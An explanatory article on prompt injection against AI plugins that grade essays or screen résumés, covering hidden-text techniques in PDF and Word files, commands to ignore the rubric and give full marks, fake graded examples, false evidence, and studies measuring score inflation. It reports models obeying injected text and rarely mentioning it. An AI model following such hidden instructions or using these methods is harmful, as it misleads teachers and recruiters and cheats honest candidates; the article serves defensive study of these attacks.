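# Security risks of AI plugins that score and review documents

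## What is a document-scoring plugin and how does it work?

A document-scoring plugin is an application add-on that sends a document to a language model for assessment and returns a score or verdict. Teachers use such plugins to mark essays, and recruiters use similar tools to sort job applications. They could also be used to check contracts or review academic papers. In most of these settings, the writer wants a good score and supplies much of the text that the model works from. If the model treats some of that text as an instruction, the writer can influence how it scores the document.

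### Models, prompts and message roles

A language model is a program that continues text. It breaks its input, called the prompt, into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and predicts one token at a time until the answer is complete. Someone chatting with a model types the prompt, whereas a document-scoring plugin assembles it from a system prompt and a document. The system prompt is a fixed set of instructions that the operator, the organisation that runs the plugin and relies on its scores, sends with every document. For marking, it might list the criteria, give the scale and fix the format of the answer.

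Model providers let developers label each piece of input with a message role, which indicates how much authority that piece has. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, compares the developer's message to a function in a programming language and the user's message to the function's arguments. The developer's message holds the rules, and the user's message holds the values to which they apply. In a plugin that scores essays, the marking scheme is the function and the essay is its argument. Unlike an argument, which cannot rewrite a function, the text of an essay can alter what a model does with its instructions, because the model processes both as one sequence of tokens.

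OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, distinguishes five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. System instructions outrank developer instructions, which outrank user instructions. Assistant messages (the model's own earlier output) and tool messages (the output of programs it has called) carry no authority by default. OpenAI reserves the system role for itself, so what most people call the system prompt reaches an OpenAI model as a developer message.

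The essay's place in this scheme is less clear. The user role covers what end users type, but OpenAI also calls it a "catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so an essay can arrive under the same label as a legitimate request. OpenAI intends models to treat commands inside file attachments and quoted text as information, with no authority unless a proper instruction grants it. It says its production models do not yet fully match this intent. OpenAI revised the document describing these rules in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.

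The plugin may be little more than a button on the marking screen. Most of the processing happens in the model backend, the server-side service that builds the prompt, calls the language model and handles its answer. The software usually also has to convert a PDF or word-processor file into plain text. This step, called text extraction, discards most of the page's appearance, including font size and text colour.

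### Five steps from upload to grade

*When your friendly AI turns against you*, a post by Efraín Reyes for the security firm Strike, describes one such plugin in an application for marking university assignments. Students upload a Word or PDF file, and a professor uses the plugin to review it in seconds.

The professor starts the plugin on a chosen document, which is step 1. The plugin sends a request, and Reyes points out two fields in it. The field entityInstanceId holds an identifier that the application gives the document before storing it, so that the backend can find the right file. The field promptType determines which instructions the model will get. Reyes does not spell out how, but the name suggests a label that the backend exchanges for a prewritten prompt. Either way the professor chooses a document and writes no instructions. (Anyone able to tamper with these fields would have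 another way in, though that is a matter of ordinary web security and has nothing to do with the wording of the essay.)

In step 2, the document goes to the backend with the predefined system prompt, and the model reviews the document. In step 3, the system stores the result in a database. In step 4, the score passes to the part of the backend that serves the professor's screen. In step 5, the professor sees a list of topics rated acceptable, partly acceptable or missing. The student receives feedback after that.

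At every step somebody controls what the data contains and somebody relies on it, and they are often different people.

| Step | What moves | Who controls its content | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The professor starts the plugin | Document identifier and prompt type | The application, through the professor's browser | The backend, to fetch the right file and the right instructions |
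| 2. The backend calls the model | System prompt and document text | The operator or its supplier writes the system prompt; the student writes the document | The model, which receives both as input |
| 3. The system stores the result | Ratings | The model, working from both texts | Any program or person that later consults the record |
| 4. The score goes back | The same ratings | Still the model | The application that displays them |
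| 5. The professor sees the outcome | Ratings by topic | Still the model | The professor, and then the student |

Reyes's student writes only in step 2 and never touches the request, the system prompt or the database. But everything from step 3 onwards depends on an answer that the model produced partly from the student's words, which are no longer visible by then. A professor who finds "acceptable" beside a topic sees a result from the university's own software.

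Untrusted content is the usual term for text that reaches the model from someone the operator has no reason to trust. An essay is untrusted content even when the student is honest, since the operator cannot tell in advance which students are. A cautious operator would trust the score no more than the essay it came from. In the five-step flow, the score receives much more trust than that, because it comes back as a finding about the essay and does not look like something the student helped to write.

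### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model departs from the operator's task. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to how developers build applications. They combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

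In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give hints but not solutions. A pupil sends an ordinary chat message demanding that it ignore those instructions and solve the problem.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text meant to influence the model into content that the application processes, and may have no access to the model itself. OpenAI gives the example of a spam filter for blog comments. A comment advertising a cryptocurrency includes a note telling language models that it is relevant and not spam. The model should still classify the comment as spam. David C describes a case closer to document scoring, in which a recruiter's system asks a model whether each CV meets the requirements, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV asking for approval.

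Document-scoring plugins mainly face indirect injection. In Reyes's account, the student has no chat window and does not start the model. The professor starts it in good faith and is also the person the injection deceives. The attack is hard for the operator to notice because the only user at the keyboard is behaving exactly as the designers expected.

Injected text also varies in content. Instruction injection adds a command, such as to give a certain score. Data injection adds information without a command. For example, a candidate might hide a list of invented skills in a CV, and the model would weigh them as evidence along with the real ones.

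### Reyes's test

Reyes tried instruction injection on the system he describes. He added a short text to the first lines of a document, one pixel high and in the same colour as the background, so that a professor skimming the file would be unlikely to notice it. In it, he told the model to ignore its original prompt and give very high ratings to anything it would otherwise have found unacceptable. The plugin had previously rated some topics well and found others deficient. Reyes reports that it changed its evaluation in his favour after he added the text.

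This is best read like a medical case report, as a single observation that shows something can happen but not how often. Reyes describes one successful demonstration and gives no count of attempts, so a reader cannot tell how many wordings were tried before one worked. A single before-and-after pair also cannot measure the size of the effect. OpenAI warns developers that a model can give different answers to the same input, so separating the effect of the hidden line from ordinary variation would take repeated runs with and without it.

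Reyes withholds the names of the system and its developer for confidentiality, which is normal after a security test, but it means that nobody else can repeat this one. He does not name the model either, and the post is undated, so the result cannot be used as evidence about the models of late 2026. He asks the reader to imagine the university application, so the system he tested may have reviewed some other kind of document.

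Strike's blog, *Insights to Stay Ahead*, presents Reyes as a "Striker", one of the company's security testers. It also advertises manual penetration testing and red teaming, in which hired experts attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. Strike therefore has much more reason to publish attacks that worked than ones that failed. This does not make the demonstration doubtful, because the method is simple and the attacker only needs to be able to upload a file.

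### The same pattern in schools and hiring

*AI Grade* is a publicly documented document-scoring plugin for Moodle, an open-source platform that schools and universities use to run courses. Brian Pool maintains the plugin, which accepts text typed into Moodle, PDF files, Word and OpenDocument files, PowerPoint presentations, and links to Google Docs and Slides. The teacher switches it on for an assignment, chooses a grade level from 3 to 12, and can upload a rubric (a marking scheme) and edit the instructions. Clicking a button then produces a grade and written feedback. The plugin's version page, Moodle's *AI Grade* (2026), lists 21 January 2026 as the release date of version 1.6.

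For each submission, the plugin sends the AI provider the student's text, the assignment's name and instructions, the grade level, and the rubric if there is one. It leaves out the student's name and email address. If the student uploaded a file, the plugin sends its text rather than the file itself, which matters for any protection tied to attachments. According to Mintz (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, trusted and untrusted text are hardest to tell apart when text is copied and pasted. A plugin that extracts a file's text and puts it into a prompt does much the same thing automatically.

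The instructions in an AI Grade prompt come from several sources, so a teacher who edits them on the assignment page controls only part of what the model receives. A site administrator can set default instructions, with separate versions for assignments with and without a rubric, and a teacher can replace them for a single assignment. The plugin's code also seems to add instructions. In May 2026, Jörg Linke, a user in Germany, complained on the plugin's page that feedback kept coming back in English although the instructions field asked for German. He suspected that the code contained a fixed English prompt. Moodle's core software also has a system instruction for text generation that an administrator can change, according to an entry in the issue tracker for Moodle's AI functions.

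The Moodle architecture beneath the plugin corresponds closely to Reyes's five steps. Moodle's *AI Subsystem*, a page for developers, describes a placement, which the user sees, a manager, which passes requests along, and a provider, which connects to the outside AI service. The manager also stores the result of each call, as the system does in Reyes's step 3. Moodle's *Providers* describes the provider as a "thin wrapper" that converts data, including the student's text, into the format the outside service needs and hands the response back.

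Moodle describes all grades and feedback from the AI Grade plugin as suggestions only, and it advises teachers to review them before making them permanent. This review gives more protection if the teacher reads the essay and forms an independent view of it than if the teacher reads only the model's feedback, because an injection that raised the grade could also have biased the feedback. The plugin supports both one-by-one and bulk grading, and the bulk mode presumably appeals to teachers because it takes less of their time.

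Another Moodle plugin, *Smart Grade AI*, produces draft grades that a teacher approves before they reach the gradebook. An optional button lets students get feedback from the model before the deadline. This is sensible for teaching, but it would also let a dishonest student test how the model responds to a hidden line of text before submitting the final version. *AI Grader Pro*, also for Moodle, logs the model used and teachers' edits, and flags for manual review any files it cannot process. Moodle's *Assignment AI* offers similar help with reviewing submissions.

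These are small products. Moodle's directory lists 143 sites for AI Grade, 52 for Assignment AI and 16 for Smart Grade AI. Institutions have installed plugins of this type, but these counts don't measure how many students receive grades from a model, because teachers can also paste essays into a chatbot and large vendors sell their own marking tools.

In hiring, the document is a résumé and the verdict determines who gets an interview. *Prompting Science Report 5* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing use of models as judges in education, hiring and research, and identifies the same risk in all three, which is that an applicant or author can hide instructions in the submission. Mintz advises organisations that screen candidates with AI to assess how someone might manipulate the system as well as how it functions. The trust relationships are much the same as in grading,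 with the candidate in the student's place and the recruiter in the professor's, though a recruiter with hundreds of applications may never open the ones that scored badly.

### An essay that needs one more point

Take an invented case. A university course uses a document-scoring plugin to mark essays on five criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The system prompt describes the criteria, the model returns five marks with a short comment on each, and the backend adds them up. The pass mark is 6 out of 10. One student hands in an essay that deserves the following marks:

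| Criterion | Honest mark |
|---|---|
| Argument | 1 |
| Evidence | 1 |
| Structure | 1 |
| Use of sources | 0 |
| Language | 2 |
| Total | 5 of 10 |

The essay fails by one point. If hidden text raises the mark for sources from 0 to 1, the essay passes with a 6, which is believable for a weak essay and gives the lecturer no particular reason to open the file. With a hidden line as blunt as the one Reyes used, the student would be aiming for a mark near 10, and a lecturer who had taught the student for a term might well question that.

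## How can text inside a document change what the model does?

A hidden line in an essay can change the mark only if the text extraction software copies it from the file into the prompt and the line then affects the model's answer. The software may discard the line, or the model may receive it and mark the essay as if it were not there.

### A quiz with a sixth problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which two current AI assistants solved an algebra problem that was not visible on the page. Howard prepared two PDF versions of a school quiz. Their printed pages looked the same, with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version had extra material in its text layer, the machine-readable text that a PDF can hold alongside its drawing of the page. This material included a sixth problem, a quadratic equation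 with the solutions 3 and 8, as well as a request that AI solvers identify themselves, a request for a cryptographic signature and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*.

Howard gave each file to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With the ordinary quiz, neither assistant went beyond the printed problems. With the altered quiz, both solved the sixth problem correctly, although Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as document content and not as instructions. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer and not on the printed page. Neither reproduced the film phrase or complied with the signing request, and neither visibly answered the question about its identity.

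Howard recorded only four runs, one for each assistant with each version, which is too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, both assistants ignored requests that looked out of place in a quiz and accepted the one that looked like a quiz question. A model that marks essays has the same difficulty, because text that looks like part of an essay is what the operator has asked it to read.

### Why a file holds text that the page does not show

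A PDF page is mostly a list of commands that draw shapes at certain positions. Software that extracts the text instead reads the character codes in the file and looks up which letters they stand for, often in tables that the file itself supplies. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF standard does not require the displayed text and the extracted text to match. Keeping the two separate is useful for search, copying and accessibility. One accessibility feature lets a file declare replacement text for a passage, so a page can display the word "safe" while the extracted text contains "fraud".

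Liu and Ming built 25 test files, each with a different such mismatch. Some carry text that the page does not show. In others, all the text is visible, but extraction returns different words or the right words in the wrong order. They ran the files through 16 PDF tools, and every tool let at least nine of the mismatches through. In March 2026 they tested seven commercial AI services with short documents built around the same mismatches. For each service, between 12 and 21 of the mismatches changed the answer in at least one of ten attempts. In 1,260 control runs without the mismatch, the false answer never appeared.

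The results depended mainly on the software that prepared the file, and much less on which model read it. Two plugins that call the same model may send it different text from the same essay, so an operator can't judge a plugin's exposure just by knowing which model it uses.

Word files have a similar weakness for a different reason. A Word file is a compressed folder that stores the body text, footnotes, comments, headers and properties in separate parts, and extraction tools differ in which parts they read. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, put unique marker strings in many locations in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and checked which ones ten widely used tools extracted. In 19 locations, at least one tool returned text that a person would not see in the normal view, and in another 12, at least one tool dropped text that a person would see.

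Dropping this text could hurt honest students. Two of the tools ignored footnotes in Word files, and 13% of the real Word documents in Li's sample had footnotes. If a plugin relied on one of these tools, a student who put every citation in a footnote might get 0 for use of sources because the citations never reached the model.

### Ways of hiding text

Reyes combined two common methods by making his hidden text tiny and matching it to the background colour. Murray (2025) lists many more methods for PDFs and web pages in *PhantomLint*, and calls matching the background colour the most common. The table groups the methods into six families.

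| Family | How the text escapes a reader | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | It matches the background or is transparent | The words, because plain text has no colour |
| Size | It is too small to notice | The words, at the same size as all the others |
| Position | It lies beyond the edge of the page or underneath an image | The words, if the extraction tool ignores page edges and overlaps |
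| Layer | It sits in a layer that is switched off, or carries Word's hidden-text setting | The words with some tools, nothing with others |
| Metadata and side parts | It sits in document properties, image descriptions, comments or speaker notes | The words, if the tool reads those parts |
| Invisible characters | Its characters have no visible shape | Character codes that the model would have to decode |

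Attackers can combine different kinds of hiding methods. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a set of test files for studying hidden text, varies both the text's position on the page and how the file displays it. Invisible characters require more work from the model than the other methods because it must decode the message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests models on such messages with different amounts of help, from no hint to a full explanation of the code.

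Whether text in a document is hidden depends on who or what is reading it. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, use the term "perception gap" for cases where tools, people and models receive different content from the same file. A lecturer who opens an essay in a PDF viewer won't see white text on a white page, but would see it in the extracted text. A person can read words inside a picture, but a model that receives only extracted text can't.

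Tools also differ in which hidden text they read. Murray found that text in a switched-off PDF layer was missing from the output of a common extraction program but still reached ChatGPT. A university that checked essays with one tool and marked them with another could miss hidden text that the marking tool reads.

Hidden text does not prove cheating. In Li's sample of real files, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text and 71% of presentations had speaker notes. An operator who rejected every file with either would reject a lot of honest work.

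### When the model reads pictures of the pages

A plugin can avoid much of this by giving the model an image of each page. The model then works from roughly what a person sees, without comments, document properties, or text beyond the edge of the page.

Many systems don't work this way. Li estimates that extracting text costs about a hundredth as much as having a model read page images. AI Grade, for example, sends its model only the extracted text. Other systems send both text and images. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude receives an image of each PDF page along with the page's text. The model still receives any hidden text, but it may notice that the text is missing from the image. This may be how Claude could tell that the sixth problem was not on Howard's printed page, though Howard did not trace how either assistant processed the file.

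Page images have weaknesses too. A model may read text that is too faint for people to see. Murray found that software for reading text in images could pick out almost-white letters on a white page, so he or she had to blur faint areas to make the software behave more like a human eye. Liu and Ming found a web service where hidden text had no effect in short PDFs but did in longer ones, possibly because the service switched from images to extracted text. A test with a one-page essay would therefore not show how such a service handles a dissertation.

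### One sequence of tokens

Once the text is out of the file, the backend builds the prompt. In the invented essay from the previous section, the student needs one more point for use of sources. If the backend simply joins its instructions to the essay, the model receives something like this, with the student's hidden sentence replaced by a description:

> Mark the essay below on five criteria: argument, evidence, structure, use of sources, language. Give 0, 1 or 2 points for each, with a one-sentence comment. Return only the marks and comments.
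>
> Essay: The canal changed the town more than the railway did. Before 1790 most goods arrived by cart, and in winter many did not arrive at all. *[a sentence about the mark for sources]* By 1820 the town had three warehouses and a bank.

The student made the extra sentence tiny and white to hide it from the lecturer. Text extraction removes that formatting, so the sentence now looks like any other in the essay. The model receives the operator's text and the student's text as a single sequence of tokens.

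Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it in February 2023, in a paper first titled *More than you've asked for* and later *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues distinguished passive delivery, such as text on a web page that a search might find, from active delivery, such as an email sent to someone whose assistant will process it. Submitting an essay is active delivery, and it is very dependable because the student knows the system will read the essay.

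In a demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, a user asked a chat application about Albert Einstein. The application fetched a prepared encyclopedia page with a hidden comment, which made the model search for a keyword the attacker had chosen. The comment took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the model's input (less than 2%), so a short passage in a long text can redirect a model. We can't infer how often the attack would work now, because the researchers built the application themselves and used a model that lacked much of the training later models have had. Murray recounts that a month later, a researcher named Riedl put white text on his own web page and got Microsoft's Bing to give out false information about him.

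### Why databases can keep commands and data apart

Databases used to have a problem that looks very similar, called SQL injection. Many applications send commands to a database in the language SQL. Suppose a university application searches for students by pasting whatever name the user types into an SQL command. Someone who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the entire database.

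Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The application sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the student's name separately. The database interprets the command before filling the slot, so nothing in the name can become part of the command. Even if the name were valid SQL, the database would just look for a student with that name.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre warns developers against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. Unlike a database, a language model does not distinguish between commands and data, and it has no separate place to put data. Developers can label the essay as data, but the label is just more text for the model to take into account.

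This is harder still when a model marks an essay, because the model has to respond to what the essay means. The operator wants the student's words to influence the mark, but only through the quality of the essay. A parameterised query doesn't have to distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable influence, because a database can find a student by comparing one name with another, without interpreting either.

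David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program that has more authority than its user and that the user tricks into misusing it for them. In the essay example, the student can't enter a mark, but the plugin can. Software engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are inherently confusable and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does.

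### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

Most developers give the instructions and the essay different message roles instead of joining them in one block. The provider's software turns these roles into special tokens that show where each message starts and whose it is. The model still receives one sequence, but with each message labeled.

The labels help only if the model has learned to act on them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to train a model to do this systematically. They argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from a stranger. They proposed an order of priority much like the one OpenAI's *Model Spec* now sets out. Under their scheme, a model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the higher-ranking ones, and ignore it or refuse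 if it conflicts.

For tasks such as summarising or translating a text, Wallace and colleagues argued that the model should not follow any instruction in the text. Marking an essay is a task of this kind. Their training worked as follows:

1. They used a language model to write prompt injections for a range of such tasks.
2. They gave a model each task together with an extra message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as part of the data, and recorded its answers.
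3. They threw out the cases where the injection had succeeded anyway.
4. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the remaining answers without the extra message, so that it would learn to behave that way unprompted.

In one training example, the task is to pick out the main verbs in a text, and the text commands the model to become a greeting bot. The correct answer lists the verbs in that command instead of obeying it. A marking model that did the same would treat the student's hidden sentence as an odd part of an essay about canals and mark it accordingly.

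The training made the model more resistant to every main type of attack that Wallace and colleagues tested, including some types that were not in the training data. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests in two tests where those requests were designed to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to put the task in the system message and other people's text in a separate user message. They said their models were probably still vulnerable to strong attacks.

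Training a model to ignore instructions in text labelled as document content has been compared to the fix for SQL injection, which stopped databases from treating what users type as privileged commands. The two defences share an aim but work differently. A database with this fix cannot run a user's name as a command, whereas training only makes a model less likely to follow an instruction in an essay, because no part of the model checks the label and blocks the text.

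*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn to respect message roles from ordinary training data as well as from deliberate training, because that data includes many conversations in which the model does what the system prompt asks. If a plugin mistakenly puts an essay in a high-authority message, the model has therefore learned to give the essay more influence than it should have. Researchers have also tried to train models to distinguish more levels of authority, but according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published method went beyond three or four.

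Evidence also suggests that models rely less on role labels than their developers intend. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built a tool that estimates, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each piece of text. They trained it on the same passages under different labels, so that only the label could distinguish them. They then applied it to a conversation that included the model's own reasoning. The tool gave that text an average score of 85% for being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when everything was wrongly labelled as the user's words. The model seemed to recognise its own reasoning by the way it was written, regardless of the label.

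In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make AI agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model was least confused about roles and 70% when it was most confused. The detailed figures for the conversation come from gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, so they may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. If the general finding does apply, a model could give a sentence in an essay more authority just because it sounds like an examiner's instructions.

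A model can recognize that text might be an attack and still follow it. Breitinger and colleagues planted a note on a disk that an AI agent was examining as evidence. The note contained a request to contact a certain web address. In a single run, the agent, which used the small open model gemma-4-12b, considered in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but contacted the address anyway.

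### Three routes to a false score

The most direct method is instruction injection, which means putting commands to the model in the document. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *\*\*Important\*\* You should give me full credits!*, tried several versions on models that grade student answers. Some replaced the rubric or the question, some supplied a false reference answer, and others gave the model a new task or a new character to play. All of them try to change what the model is supposed to do. In a simple test, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that a single command raised essay marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale.

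Li and colleagues also measured how much attention Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave to each sentence of the prompt. (Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input.) When they added a command, attention to the rubric fell slightly, and the command received more attention than the rubric did. This fits the idea that a command competes with the operator's instructions. It is weak evidence about causes, though, because the warnings that received the most attention were not the ones that worked best.

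**False evidence.** The student in the essay example could instead use data injection by hiding a list of books that the essay never uses. The model would still follow its instructions, but it would find a list of sources and perhaps give 1 point instead of 0. Its comment might also praise the student's reading.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that more than 90% of the hidden injections in real résumés were of this kind, mostly lists of skills and invented experience. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a likely reason from the same research. Many hiring systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then score those fields. A false skill fits into a field and gets scored, but a command fits none of them, so it may be dropped before scoring.

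False evidence can mislead current assistants too. In October 2026, Li hid two false claims in a compliance report, one about a security certificate and one that the supplier was approved. Li gave the report to eight AI systems, ten times each. In 52 of the 80 trials, the system repeated a false claim without pointing out anything odd. Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot did so every time, and ChatGPT never did. Li could not see inside these products, so the hidden text may never have reached ChatGPT's model, or the model may have disregarded it.

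However, false claims in a document don't always change a model's verdict. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which eight models reviewed software containing comments that falsely said someone had already checked the code. The comments made no significant difference to the models' verdicts. A bare assurance that the work is good may affect a verdict less than invented details of the kind the model is checking for.

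**Fake graded examples.** Many grading systems include a few sample answers with their marks to show the model how strict to be. Li and colleagues exploited this by placing 32 invented examples before a student's answer. Each example paired an answer, however poor, with full marks and a favourable explanation. After reading enough of them, the model could start to treat full marks as normal. The number of examples mattered more than the quality of any one. This attack changes the standard the model applies without changing the question, the rubric or the student's own answer.

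Only a command looks like an instruction. It addresses the marker about the marking, which an essay has no reason to do, so software can search for it. A false list of sources reads like a real one, and its wording doesn't reveal whether it is untrue or hidden from the visible page. The fake examples don't tell the model to do anything either, and they resemble material that an operator might have supplied. In tests by Li and colleagues, guard models (separate models that check text for injection) caught most of the commands the researchers wrote by hand but missed more of the fake examples. A lecturer who saw 32 graded answers at the top of an essay would know that something was wrong, but could mistake an extra line in the bibliography for the student's own work, even in plain sight.

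The boundary between a claim and a command is not always clear. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a note saying "this file has been verified irrelevant". A human investigator would take it as a claim to check, while a model might take it as an order to skip the file. In one of their tests, a disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note saying that the animals were triceratopses and that the rhinoceros label should be disregarded. When asked whether there were any pictures classified as rhinos, the model said no and cited the note. Because the note contained both a false claim and a command, we can't tell from the answer which of them led the model to say no.

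## How far can an injected document move a score?

In controlled experiments, injected text has moved scores by anywhere from nothing to most of the scale. The effect depends on the model, the content of the text and its position in the document. Researchers have tested essays, short exam answers, program code, résumés and research papers, usually by grading the same document with and without the injected text. Most made sure the text reached the model, so their figures exclude attempts that fail because the extraction software drops the hidden text.

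### Forty thousand gradings

One of the most careful experiments, *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The researchers asked language models to grade 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer professional papers from the research archive SSRN. Each paper could get 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of ten, which is the same scale as in the invented essay that needs one more point.

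Each model graded every paper in its original form and in six altered versions, each with one of two injected commands at the beginning, middle or end. The short command was a single sentence telling the model to disregard its instructions and give full points. The long one was a paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions, demanded a perfect score on every criterion and told the model not to mention the message. Each model graded each version ten times, for a total of about 40,000 gradings. This repetition separates the effect of the injection from ordinary variation, which Reyes's single test could not do.

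| Model | Effect on the score | Most effective injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Close to zero | Long text at the end, with a very small rise |
| GPT-5.2, with and without reasoning | Too small to matter in practice | Little difference between positions |
| Gemini 3 Pro | More than 10 percentage points in the worst conditions | Long text at the beginning or middle of the longer papers |
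| GPT-4o mini | Nearly 20 percentage points on average | Long text at the end |

Across the three frontier model families (all but GPT-4o mini), the average rise was 2.6 percentage points. A plugin normally calls only one model, so an operator is unlikely to see that average. The expected rise would be about zero with Claude Opus 4.5, and with Gemini 3 Pro it would depend on the document's length and the position of the injected text.

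The long injection had more than twice the effect of the short one on the frontier models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. Wanjura and colleagues suggest that length, a tone of authority and specific demands all make an injection more effective. Their two injections differ in all three, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

The frontier models mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of gradings. They mentioned the short text more often than the long one (2.3% against 0.6%), perhaps because the long one included an instruction not to mention it. Position made a larger difference. The models mentioned text in the middle of a paper in 4.1% of gradings, and text at either end in 0.1%. Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted the injections best, mentioned them in 0.1% of its gradings. A lecturer using such a model would get a fair mark for the essay but would almost never learn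 that the student had tried to cheat.

### What the averages do to a mark of 5

On a ten-point scale, 10 percentage points equal one mark. The invented essay deserves 5 and needs 6 to pass. The average increase for frontier models would raise it to about 5.3, which still fails. The average increase for GPT-4o mini would raise it to about 7, which passes. In the conditions where Gemini 3 Pro did worst, the essay would get slightly more than 6 and pass.

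The model awards whole points, so no essay actually gets 5.3. If an injection either adds one mark or does nothing, an average rise of 0.26 marks would mean that about one essay in four gained a mark. A student one mark short of passing would then have roughly a one-in-four chance of passing, although the real pattern of gains may differ from this simple one. Wanjura and colleagues call the frontier average negligible for most practical grading, which is fair for a class average but less so for an essay next to the pass mark.

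An injected document can move a score much further in a less protected system. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* tested a grading prompt that contained no warning about instructions in the essay. The command that added an average of 6.43 points out of 27 raised every essay by at least 2 points and one by 16. The average gain equals about 2.4 marks out of 10, which would lift the failing essay to 7.4.

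### Counting successes and measuring gains

An average gain does not tell us how many students benefit. Li and colleagues, who tested attacks on models that grade exam answers, therefore reported two figures. Let *sᵢ* be the mark for answer *i* without the injection, *s′ᵢ* the mark with it, *R* the range of the marking scale and *N* the number of attempts. Then:

> Attack success rate = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**[*s′ᵢ* > *sᵢ*]
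>
> Average score improvement = (1/*N*) × Σ (*s′ᵢ* − *sᵢ*) / *R*

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The first formula therefore gives the share of answers whose mark went up by any amount. The second gives the average change as a fraction of the scale, and answers whose marks fell reduce this average.

Suppose four answers, marked on a scale from 0 to 3, deserve 0, 1, 1 and 2. If an injection raises the first mark from 0 to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the success rate and the average improvement are both 25%. If a different injection adds one mark each to two of the answers, the success rate rises to 50%, but the average improvement falls to about 17%. Every school-leaving essay gained, so their success rate would be 100%, with an average improvement of 24%.

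The success rate can make an attack look stronger than it is, because models don't always give the same answer the same mark and some of the rises it counts would have happened without the attack. It can also make an attack look weaker, because an answer that already has full marks can't rise and so is never counted as a success.

### Three attacks on five graders

Li and colleagues used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. The graders were GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They assumed a realistic attacker, a student who does not know the model, rubric or question in advance and has to prepare one piece of text that will work on any question.

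The researchers tried three kinds of attack. The first used short commands they wrote by hand. In the second, another language model wrote the text, checked what scores the text produced on practice questions, and tried again. The third placed 32 fake graded examples before the student's answer. The average success rate across the graders and question sets was 56.9% without added defences, and the rates were lower when the researchers added some.

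The results behind the average varied widely by model and type of injected text. With Llama-3.1-8B, the handwritten commands raised the mark of every answer, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale depending on the question set. With Gemini 3 Flash, they succeeded on 84% to 91% of answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the handwritten and automatically written texts both succeeded less than 10% of the time, and in some question sets they slightly lowered the average mark. However, the fake examples succeeded on 20% to 72% of the answers Claude graded.

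The fake examples worked where commands failed because training against prompt injection mostly teaches a model to disregard misplaced instructions, and the examples contain none. Operators also want a grader to adjust its standard to the examples they give it, and a model that does this can be misled by fake ones.

One of the fake examples even gave full marks to a blank answer. With 32 examples like this, the generous scoring looks like a policy rather than a mistake. The method comes from earlier research on "many-shot jailbreaking", which gets a model to break its safety rules by filling a long prompt with examples of a model doing so. Li and colleagues think that commercial models resist commands better because their developers have prepared them for well-known attacks, and that this preparation does not extend to unfamiliar ones. Claude's results fit that explanation but don't prove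 it.

**Why the automated attacker learned so little.** The second attack adapted PAIR, a method in which one model attacks another and uses the replies to improve its text. In PAIR's original setting, the replies are written answers, so a refusal might show which part of the request caused it, and the attacker can change that part.

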